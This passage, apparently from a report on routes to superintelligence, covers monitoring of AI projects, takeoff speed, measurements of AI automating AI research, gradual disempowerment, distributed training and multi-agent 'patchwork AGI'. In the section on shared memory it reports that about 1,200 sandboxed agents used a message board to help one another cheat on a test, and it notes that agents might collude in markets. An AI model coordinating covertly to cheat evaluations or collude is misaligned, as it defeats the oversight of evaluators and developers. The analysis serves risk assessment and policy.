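The Soviet biological weapons program is a closer comparison, because much of the work looked like civilian industry. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon began expanding its program under cover of a civilian organization, Biopreparat. The treaty had no inspectors. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. The scale of the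 program became clear only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

Those 16 years are longer than the 14 that the hidden project in *Plan A* would need. But a large data center is easier to spot than a laboratory, and an AI agreement would presumably include inspections. The Hugging Face break-in suggests that an AI project could also have an accident that outsiders notice, like the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk.

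Inspectors can miss a secret program if they inspect only what a government declares. IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear research center before 1991 but did not discover that Iraq was also trying to enrich uranium for a bomb. Late discovery can also make a program harder to stop. The Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery* argues that if the United States had discovered Israel's Dimona reactor a year or two earlier, pressure on the French and Norwegian suppliers might have ended the project. Detection does not stop a program by itself. South Africa completed its bombs even though a Soviet satellite had found its test site in 1977.

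Alex Bollfrass, a nuclear security researcher, used declassified files to measure how well intelligence agencies had tracked nuclear programs. In a 2018 article for Good Authority, he reports that American and British estimates were correct well over 90 percent of the time, while West and East German agencies were wrong about half the time. Since the 1960s, agencies had underestimated programs' progress ten times as often as they had overestimated it.

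His results support inspecting declared AI data centers even if the real worry is hidden ones. Stricter inspections of civilian nuclear plants tended to improve intelligence about a country's whole nuclear program, because the inspectors' presence made secret work harder. The results are less encouraging about tracking chips through trade, since intelligence agencies were usually less accurate about programs that imported much of their equipment, such as Pakistan's.

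The record probably makes detection look easier than it was. As *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) points out, the public would not know about nuclear weapons work that a state had successfully hidden. Bollfrass's 90 percent is also the share of estimates that were correct, not the share of secret programs found in time. For AI, that share could be considerably lower, since a project might need only a few buildings and a small staff.

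### When monitoring exposes other secrets

A state might refuse close monitoring even if it did not intend to cheat. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the access that proves compliance can also reveal weaknesses a rival could exploit in a war. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies their argument to AI. An inspector who checks whether a data center is training a forbidden model might also learn how quickly a country can bring its chips into use, which sites do military work and how a leading company trains its models.

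Disagreement over inspections helped to prevent a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1963. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspections would have provided reassurance, but they would also have given spies an opportunity. Early that year the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year on its territory, and the United States wanted seven. They could not agree, and the treaty they signed later that year still allowed underground tests.

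Better technology may not solve this. A power meter reveals much less than an inspector walking around a building, which is a strong argument for the method that Kimpson and colleagues tested. But Daley warns that a rival could combine the meter's readings with satellite images, job advertisements and supply records to work out a laboratory's research schedule. It could also store the data and analyze it later with better AI. A government that fears this will allow less monitoring, which leaves its rival less certain and more likely to demand greater access.

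Daley proposes designing equipment that reports only whether a state is complying, and letting that state check exactly what the equipment has recorded. He admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile government. The equipment would also have to be installed at sites that inspectors already know about. To find a secret data center, they would still have to search buildings, question people or rely on spies, which are the methods governments have most reason to resist. Scher adds that a government could use the same powers at home to suppress political opponents or legitimate research.

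## Gradual development

Superintelligence could also arrive through years of improvements that outsiders can follow. Development is gradual if no single advance covers much of the distance from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and the takeoff lasts at least several years.

Progress can be continuous and still extremely fast. If some measure of AI's ability doubled every week, no single week would bring a leap, but after half a year the measure would be 67 million times higher.

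### Takeoff speeds

Gradual development covers all of Bostrom's slow takeoffs, which last decades or more, and any moderate takeoffs that last several years. His categories are hard to apply during a takeoff because people may disagree for years about when AI reached roughly human level.

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. At 3 percent growth a year, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent.

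Christiano's "slow" takeoff would still be fast by ordinary standards. If world output doubled between the start of 2030 and the end of 2033, then doubled again during 2034, it would meet his test for a slow takeoff, but the whole change would take five years, which Bostrom would call moderate. Christiano expected a slow takeoff to transform the world sooner than a fast one, because AI systems somewhat weaker than the decisive ones would already have had enormous effects.

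The test also measures AI's effect on the economy, which can lag behind its capabilities. A company that kept its best systems for its own research could go through much of a takeoff before world output changed. Output might then jump, and the takeoff would fail Christiano's test even though the AI had improved steadily for years.

### When AI research feeds on itself

Bostrom uses a simple equation to explain why a takeoff might speed up:

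rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort applied to improving the system. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, so it is high when a lot of effort achieves little. At first, people supply nearly all the effort. Once AI does much of the research, each improvement in the AI also increases the effort available for the next one.

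Whether this causes an explosion depends on recalcitrance. Let *I* be the AI's research ability as a multiple of the human staff's. Suppose the AI has just matched the staff (*I* = 1) and taken over all their work. Optimization power then equals *I*.

If recalcitrance stays constant at 2 years, ability *I* grows at a rate of *I*/2 per year. Ability then grows exponentially, as *I* = e<sup>*t*/2</sup>, and doubles every 17 months. If recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to ability, as 2*I*, the rate is *I*/(2*I*), or one half per year, and ability grows linearly, as *I* = 1 + *t*/2.

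| Years since AI took over the research | Ability, constant recalcitrance | Ability, rising recalcitrance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 2 |
| 4 | 7.4 | 3 |
| 6 | 20 | 4 |
| 8 | 55 | 5 |
| 10 | 148 | 6 |

With rising recalcitrance, the AI does six times as much research after ten years, but the remaining problems are six times as hard, so it improves no faster than at the start. The original human staff would have made the same progress if the problems had not become harder. If recalcitrance rose more slowly than ability, progress would speed up, though each doubling of ability would take longer than the last. If recalcitrance fell, each doubling would take less time, and takeoff could take months or days instead of years.

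Bostrom gave some reasons to expect low recalcitrance near human level. Developers might be able to run a promising system on far more hardware, and a system that had just learned to read well could absorb the world's libraries. Developers now seem to have less hardware and text left to add suddenly than they did in 2014, because they already train on enormous clusters and on much of the text available online.

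### How much AI research AI already does

Three organizations published relevant measurements in the autumn of 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested public models for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026) covers the tasks that the company's researchers hand to AI agents. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates the share of the company's research that its model Claude leads.

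| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Length of task that public models complete half the time (Kinniment and colleagues) | About 1 hour, March 2025 | Up to 27 hours, November 2026 |
| Research tasks of two to four hours that agents complete unaided (OpenAI) | 23%, March 2026 | 46%, October 2026 |
| Model research and development that Claude leads (Anthropic) | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |

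*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the time horizon, the length of task at which a model has a 50 percent chance of success. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people took. The 27-hour figure comes from a newer, harder set of tasks, so it is not strictly comparable with the 2025 figure.

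Progress can be both continuous and fast. Kinniment and her co-authors found that horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly in software, were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. At that rate, the horizon would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in autumn 2028.

But a model that succeeds half the time still needs someone to catch its failures, and the 27-hour tasks have answers that a computer can check. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The choice of a research direction is similarly hard to check, and an AI that chose badly could not run a research program by itself.

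OpenAI's estimated success rates for coding agents vary widely by task. Agents completed 79 percent of jobs that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the success rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 percent in March to 35 percent in October.

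These percentages cover only work that researchers chose to delegate, so they do not mean that AI does 46 percent of OpenAI's research. If researchers delegate harder work as agents improve, the success rate will understate progress. An earlier OpenAI report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026), found that agents worked 3.1 days for every day of human labor. But very little of their output was high-level planning, and people still decided which ideas to pursue.

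*Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) explains that Anthropic counts work as led by Claude if the model can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. None of the work was fully automated.

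The rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months is striking, even allowing for an AI having done the rating. But the share of tasks Claude leads doesn't measure how much it contributes to progress. If the work that people still lead delays each new model, Claude could lead most of the other tasks without speeding up development much.

### From faster research to an explosion

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds its own successors.

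Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The main published measure is the company's own version of an index that combines many test results into one score. Gaining twice as many points a year does not necessarily mean that AI becomes useful twice as fast. Mowshowitz adds that the scores of the public models alone could be read as one jump followed by the old pace. The acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's internal models are included.

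If METR is right, AI must be multiplying researchers' work by much more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out roughly how much. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Her estimate has three steps:

1. Progress comes from both computing power and better algorithms. Computing power did not start growing faster, so algorithms had to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
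2. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and experiments, and experiments use compute. If the two matter equally, research output is proportional to √(labor × compute). With compute unchanged, two to three times the output takes four to nine times the labor.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times the labor.

Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold gain, which fits. But when METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it thought a staff survey provided little evidence, partly because people find it hard to judge such gains accurately.

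Cotra's last step, in which ten times the labor yields twice the progress, is what Bostrom calls rising recalcitrance. Progress could still be explosive because the labor comes from AI that keeps improving and that companies can copy. She calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks METR's findings strongly support the conclusion that AI will soon automate all AI research. He thinks they only moderately support the further conclusion that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence.

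For the second to be true, better AI must provide more research labor, the labor must produce more research despite limited compute, and the research must produce better AI. Davidson sees strong new evidence that better AI provides more research labor. He thinks the doubled pace rules out the view that a shortage of compute makes extra labor nearly useless, but the shortage could still become serious later. He finds only slight new evidence that the research produces better AI, and concludes that an explosion "could go either way". He expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster even without an explosion.

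Davidson's caution seems right. One year of progress at double speed is good evidence that AI is helping to improve AI, but we can't tell much from it about whether each round of improvement will be larger than the last.

### What would keep development gradual

Some part of AI research would have to stay slow, or people would have to slow it down. Coding is no longer the obvious candidate. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Thomas Kwa of METR, analyzing this figure, considers how far work other than coding limits the gain. If AI made part of the work instantaneous and left the rest unchanged, then

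largest possible speedup = 1 ÷ share of the work that AI cannot speed up

If automation can't speed up half of the work in research, research can at most double in speed. If the share is a tenth, the limit is ten times, and if it is a hundredth, the limit is a hundred times. Gradual development therefore depends on this share staying fairly large. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort, and thinks compute may become a more important limit as others disappear. Compute could plausibly slow progress because chip factories and power plants take years to build, but only until somebody finds a way to learn more from each experiment.

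Companies could also make development gradual by slowing down on purpose. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist called for a voluntary slowdown by companies and mandatory safety rules. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for a coordinated slowdown. If their companies' research does speed itself up, development may be gradual only if people choose to slow it down.

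### Losing control without a leap

A slow takeoff would leave several dangers in place. Companies could install AI with the same hidden fault in thousands of organizations before anyone noticed. Competition could gradually weaken safety standards, and a few firms or officials could accumulate power year by year.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if no AI ever tried to seize power. It starts from the fact that institutions serve people partly because institutions need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Culture depends on human writers and audiences. If AI can fill these roles better or more cheaply, institutions have less reason to serve people.

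This could happen without anyone intending it. A company that keeps its human managers may lose business to one that replaces them with AI, and a government may hand decisions to AI because a rival state decides faster. People could still vote and make laws, but losing influence in one area would weaken their influence in others. For example, automated companies could spend their profits on political influence and use AI to shape what voters read. Kulveit and his co-authors think that people might eventually be unable to meet even their basic needs. Making each AI obey its owner would not solve the problem, because owners would still be under pressure to compete.

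States that live on oil revenue offer a partial comparison. A government that can pay its soldiers without taxing its citizens has less to fear from a strike, and many such governments are undemocratic. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions can outlast the economic conditions that helped create them, at least if they are strong to begin with. However, Norway still needs its citizens to run its courts, army and oil industry, and it would not need them under full automation.

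Another objection is that people with capable and loyal AI advisers would see the danger coming and could use them to organize against it. This is a good objection if most people have such advisers while they still have political power, but a weaker one if the best systems belong to a few companies and governments.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world a great deal, but over decades. They reject the idea that AI is a new kind of mind that humanity must compete with. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products, and adopting those products. Adoption, they think, is limited by how fast people and organizations can change. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, because they had to redesign their buildings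 and retrain their workers. Hospitals and other places where mistakes are dangerous have even more reason to go slowly.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. A system can be very capable without having the authority to act, and they expect companies and governments to keep that authority through audits, monitoring and restrictions on what AI may do. More and more human work would then consist of supervising AI. On this view, even rapid progress in laboratories would not cause sudden change outside them.

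Their argument is strongest for hospitals and factories and weakest for AI companies, whose staff can use a new model as soon as it is ready. By Anthropic's figures, the share of the company's research led by Claude rose from almost none to a quarter in half a year. Slow adoption elsewhere would not prevent an intelligence explosion inside such a company, although it might delay the effects. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that he was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks.

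In a 2025 reply, *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project objected that doctors, lawyers and programmers had started using chatbots without waiting for their institutions' approval. That is evidence against slow adoption by individuals, but it doesn't show that organizations will quickly let AI make important decisions.

The two sides published a joint essay in *Asterisk* magazine in November 2025. They agreed that AI able to do everything people can would not be a normal technology, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. Much of their remaining disagreement is about whether such AI will arrive soon.

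Slow adoption does not refute the argument of Kulveit and his co-authors, because the process they describe could take decades. Their argument depends on why people stay in charge. If organizations keep people in charge only because AI still makes too many mistakes, that protection will weaken as AI improves. Human control could last much longer if laws require it and voters insist on it.

### Warning or habit

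Gradual progress gives people more chances to notice a problem and respond, and sometimes they do. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks. In August it further restricted its Astra model because of its possible hacking abilities, and the computing power for training and experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in a week. But researchers moved much of that capacity to other models, which offset about 85 percent of the fall, so OpenAI's total training fell much less.

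People may also stop noticing gradual changes. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) notes how little daily life changed when computers passed the popular version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to convince people in conversation that it is human. Carrying on as before may have been sensible, since the milestone itself did little harm. But if people judge each new system only against the previous one, they may accept a series of small changes that they would have refused all at once.

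Even specialists can misjudge a gradual trend. Mowshowitz recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by 15 to 30 percent in 2026. METR's estimate for Anthropic was closer to 100 percent.

It can also be hard to tell when a gradual trend has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which it defines as AI improving twice as fast as it did before AI contributed much to the research. In a filing for investors in early November 2026, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. The same week, Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed it.

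## Distributed development

People use "distributed" to mean three things. One is a developer training a single model on chips at many sites. Another is many systems or people together doing what a superintelligence could, even if none of them could do it alone. The third is many independent actors each having advanced AI.

A company could train a very capable model across four data centers, keep the only copy of the weights and run the model as a single system. That is distributed training, with one system and one owner. The company could instead train the model in one building and run 10,000 copies, which divide up research that no copy could do alone. If the group is superintelligent, the superintelligence is spread over many systems, but one company still controls them all. Or the company could train the model in one building and publish the weights, and a hundred organizations could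 each run one copy for their own purposes. There would then be many independent holders, but no distributed training and no group of systems working together.

### Training one model at many sites

Training a large model means repeating one step, often hundreds of thousands of times. Chips process a batch of text, calculate how each weight should change (the gradient) and update the weights. Usually, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes different text, and all the groups combine their gradients before any takes the next step. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, explains that this keeps the copies identical but requires very fast connections, and that one slow or broken chip can hold up all the others. Meta's training run for Llama 3 405B had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours.

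Ordinary internet connections are far too slow for this method. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers a home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second and a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights. Exchanging a 32-bit number for every weight once would take about eight days. Training took about 235,000 updates, so communication alone would take around 5,000 years.

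Google DeepMind's DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", lets the sites work alone for long stretches:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the text for *H* steps, without contacting the others.
3. The sites compare their new weights with the old ones and average the differences.
4. They use the average to update the shared model, and start again from the result.

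The average difference is

Δ = average over all sites of (*θ*<sub>start</sub> − *θ*<sub>site</sub>)

where *θ*<sub>start</sub> is the shared set of weights at the beginning of the round and *θ*<sub>site</sub> is what one site has after *H* steps. The update treats Δ as if it were an ordinary gradient and adds momentum from earlier rounds, which gives a much better model than simply averaging the copies.

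The sites now communicate only once every *H* steps. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) found that eight sites communicating 500 times less trained a language model as well as the usual method did. In Epoch AI's example, that would cut communication time from 5,000 years to ten. Sending 4-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones would cut it to about 15 months.

Later versions reduce the waiting. In Streaming DiLoCo, the sites exchange one part of the model at a time and keep training meanwhile. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) also lets them work at different speeds. A central program merges the updates as soon as a minimum number of sites have sent theirs, and the others catch up later. If a site processed twice as much text as another in the same number of steps, its update gets four times the weight. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips that each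 failed about once a year, a system that kept all its chips in step did useful work 40 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent when the chips were divided into 16 independent groups.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. In separate experiments, Gemma 4 models trained with the method scored 64.1 percent on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4 percent for conventional training.

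However, the loss of quality grows with the number of sites. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight lowers quality as much as cutting the training compute by a third. If that trend continued, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a single data center to produce an equally good model.

### Who trains this way

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between large cloud companies that train across their own data centers and communities that train over the internet without central control. The cloud companies have far more hardware. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes data centers that can work together on a single training job, connected by a dedicated network the company has built. One reason to spread training across sites is that it may be easier to find one gigawatt of electricity in each of ten places than ten gigawatts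 in one. But in *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first.

Community projects are much smaller. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that, in March 2026, was the largest anyone had trained over the internet with contributors around the world. About 20 participants contributed, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, according to Clark's *ImportAI 449*. They exchanged updates every 30 steps, sending only the 64 largest of every 4,096 numbers and saving the rest to add to later updates. Anyone with the hardware could join. A scoring program checked a sample of the contributions to see whether each one improved the model, and rejected participants who seemed to be copying others.

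The table compares this model with three others trained over long distances and with Grok 4, which had the largest training run known to Epoch AI. For the first four, compute is approximately 6 × parameters × tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 1/8,000 |
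| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1/1,700 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1/1,000 |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 1/750,000 |
| Grok 4 | Not published | Not published | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 1 |

Covenant-72B performs about as well as Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 70B. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects, it scored 67.1 percent and Llama 2 scored 65.6 percent. Orion-100B has more parameters, but its developer stopped training after two days because of the cost. The developer was testing a different method, which splits the model itself among the participants so that each needs only one chip. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that the model trained about 65 percent as fast as it would have on the same chips in one data center.

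The compute used in training runs over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier models. Epoch AI calculates that internet projects would catch up in five and a half years, around the middle of 2031, if both trends continued, but it doubts that they will. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, could have completed a training run of only 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 100 days. A network with as much investment as Bitcoin's, about $30 billion, could manage 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. The main obstacle now seems to be paying for enough chips rather than connecting them, and a company that can afford the chips will usually prefer to put them in data centers. So if distributed training does produce a superintelligence, one company will probably own all the sites.

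### Superintelligence made of many parts

Bostrom's path of networks and organizations starts from the fact that people already achieve more together than alone. Writing, universities and the internet made humanity collectively more capable without changing anyone's brain very much. In his book, Bostrom imagines a planet called MegaEarth, with our means of communication but a million times as many people. It would have hundreds of thousands of scientists as gifted as Newton or Einstein, all alive at once, and he counts it as a loosely connected collective superintelligence.

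Bostrom doubted that better-organized humans would reach superintelligence in practice. He also considered the idea that the internet might one day "wake up". One objection is that machine intelligence is hard to build even on purpose, so it is unlikely to appear by accident. Bostrom found it more plausible that many people would improve search engines and other software over many years, until the whole system became intelligent.

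These doubts are weaker for networks of AI systems, which their owners can copy and reorganize at will. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed that such a network could take the place of a single superintelligent mind, an idea Drexler called comprehensive AI services. Drexler's slides for *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019) argue that AI can automate research and development, because it consists of tasks, and AI systems perform tasks. Research and development also produces AI systems, so the automated process then improves its own tools, until it can supply a service for practically any task.

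In distributed development, no single system has to do everything. If a hospital wanted help with a new kind of scan, one service might collect the data, another might train a narrow system to read the scans, and a third might test it. The collection of services is general because it can develop new ones. In a talk at EA Global, Drexler said that such a technology base is not itself an agent, and that agents are only one of its products. Superintelligent abilities would therefore not require a single mind with its own goals.

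Drexler was right to expect AI companies to automate their own research. But these companies have mostly trained one general model for many tasks, which they increasingly sell as an agent that can carry out a long project by itself. Customers have reason to prefer this, because someone who buys a dozen narrow services has to make them work together. His argument still shows that superintelligence could take the form of services, but it has not predicted well what companies build.

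*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, suggests that general intelligence might first appear in a network of AI agents that nobody designed as a whole. The paper calls this possibility "patchwork AGI". In its example, four agents write a financial report that none of them could produce alone. One finds company filings and market news, another extracts the figures, a third runs code to analyze the trends, and the fourth assigns these jobs and combines the results.

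Tomašev and colleagues expect networks of specialized AI agents partly because frontier models are too expensive for most tasks. A business will often choose a cheaper specialist that is good enough. The network might become general gradually, as agents acquire more skills, or suddenly, if someone introduced a better program for assigning the work. Since no laboratory would have built the whole system, people might not recognize what it could do. Tomašev and colleagues propose watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems in a wide range of subjects that none of their members can solve alone.

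Their hypothesis is about AGI, so reaching superintelligence would take a further step. One of its premises has also become weaker. When they wrote, most models could not reliably complete software tasks that took a person three hours, whereas the best public models now often complete much longer ones. As individual agents improve, there is less need for specialists. Cost and the amount of work are still good reasons to use many agents, but those agents may increasingly be copies of one general model.

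### What the parts need

The members of such a group have to exchange information. Tomašev and colleagues point to shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent, which lets agents from different developers work together. Communication gets harder to manage as a group grows, because *n* agents form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs. A group of 1,200 agents has 719,400 pairs, but if one agent coordinates the others, the group needs only 1,199 connections. A human manager could not deal with so many people directly, but an AI coordinator might, which would avoid layers of management. However, a mistake by that coordinator could affect the whole group.

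A group also needs somebody to split the problem into parts that will fit together again. Errors accumulate as agents pass work along. Suppose a project involves 20 handovers and each goes right 95 percent of the time. The chance that all go right is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 36 percent. If a checker catches and corrects four out of five errors, the chance rises to 82 percent. Large teams of agents should therefore do best at work that is easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, and worse at choosing what to work on.

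The third requirement is shared memory. An agent can attend to only a limited amount of text at once, so a long project needs a record that outlasts any one agent's work. Without it, agents may repeat one another's experiments or rely on results that others have disproved. But a shared record can spread a false result to every agent that reads it.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, which Greenblatt (2026) summarizes, found that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used a message board to help one another cheat on a test. The board gave them a way to communicate and a shared memory that nobody had intended them to have. This is strong evidence that large numbers of agents can organize themselves, but weaker evidence that such a group is more intelligent than its members. Showing that would require comparing agents that work together with the same number working alone,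 using the same amount of compute.

The teams of agents that do AI research at OpenAI still depend on people to decide which ideas to pursue. This is closer to the reverse of what Tomašev and colleagues require of a patchwork AGI, which can include human workers only if the agents set the objectives and give people narrow tasks.

### When a group counts as one intellect

A large company can design an aircraft, though no single employee could. It may also reach conclusions that most of its decision-makers reject. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, whose work on group agents Tomašev and colleagues cite, have studied such cases. For example, three directors might agree that their company should build a factory only if demand is high enough and the government will grant a permit.

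| | Is demand high enough? | Will the permit be granted? | Should the company build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on the first two questions and accepts what follows from the answers, the company will build the factory, although two of its three directors think it shouldn't. The company's reasons are consistent, but most of the directors don't accept all of them, so it is reasonable to treat the company as an agent in its own right.

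Markets are a harder case. When a flood closes a large copper mine, the price of copper rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it even if they don't know about the flood. The market has in a sense solved a problem too complicated for any of them. But nobody can get a market to design a vaccine, for instance, without offering enough money for a company to take the job. The market also has no overall plan, since each participant follows their own.

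The important differences are that a company can take on a problem it is given and stick to one plan for solving it. Both are matters of degree. A badly run company may be little more than a collection of quarreling departments, and Bostrom thought that a collective might eventually become a single mind if its members grew increasingly connected. Thousands of copies of one model, working from the same memory and instructions, would already be more unified than any human company.

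Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance, so a group can have superintelligent abilities without being one intellect. But it must vastly outperform today's companies and markets as well as individuals. Unity matters more for a decisive strategic advantage, because someone has to hold that advantage. A company could direct a unified group of superintelligent agents toward its own ends, while the abilities of a market belong to nobody in particular. Tomašev and colleagues warn, however, that agents in a market might collude. It could also be very hard to establish who was responsible if something went wrong there.

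### Many independent holders

The leading AI companies are close competitors. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), Anthropic and Amazon, Microsoft, and Meta have all had the largest one at some point. OpenAI used only about 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half.

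Ownership of the hardware is more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Distributed development at the frontier therefore means development by a handful of companies, most of them American.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, give many more people access to advanced AI. Small organizations can also develop models in the open. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes a training run by a team with ten full-time employees, which is publishing its data, its design and its predictions of how well the training will go. The model has 535 billion parameters but uses 23 billion at a time. Training it on the planned 18 trillion tokens would take about 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which is five times the compute used for Covenant-72B but about 1/200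 of that used for Grok 4.

Open weights limit how far ahead a project can get. If the best downloadable model is always six months behind the best internal one, the leading project can never be more than six months ahead of what everyone else can use, however slow its rivals' own research is. This limit matters less in a short takeoff, which the leader could finish before anyone published a comparable model. The limit would disappear if developers stopped publishing their best weights.

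Having the same weights does not give everyone the same power, either. A company with a million H100s can run a hundred times as many copies of a model as one with 10,000. If superintelligence comes from many copies working together, only the company with more chips might have it, even though both have the same model.

There are good arguments that the world would be safer if many parties had advanced AI. People with AI comparable to an aggressor's could find and repair the weaknesses the aggressor wanted to use, and would be harder to intimidate. Outside researchers can examine an open model for faults without its developer's permission. And if one project gave its AI the wrong goals, other capable systems might contain it.

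But more holders also mean more chances for something to go wrong. If each of *n* holders independently has a probability *p* of causing a disaster in a given year, then

chance of at least one disaster = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If *p* were 1 percent, for example, the chance would be about 10 percent with ten holders and 63 percent with a hundred. Competition could also raise *p*, because more rivals lead to fewer precautions in Armstrong et al.'s racing model.

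The formula is too pessimistic if other holders can stop a disaster before it spreads. It can also be misleading because holders who run copies of the same open model are not independent. A hidden fault in the model could affect all of them at once, so they could not rely on one another for protection.

Much therefore depends on whether defense is easier than attack. Software companies that get a powerful model first can use it to fix flaws in their products before criminals exploit them, as Anthropic's partners could with Claude Mythos Preview. Defense may be much harder against an engineered virus, because one release could start a pandemic and vaccines take time to make and distribute. Releasing a model's weights is easier to justify when others can contain its worst uses. Nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them, so a developer that is unsure should give defenders access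 first.

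## Brain emulation and the enhancement of human minds

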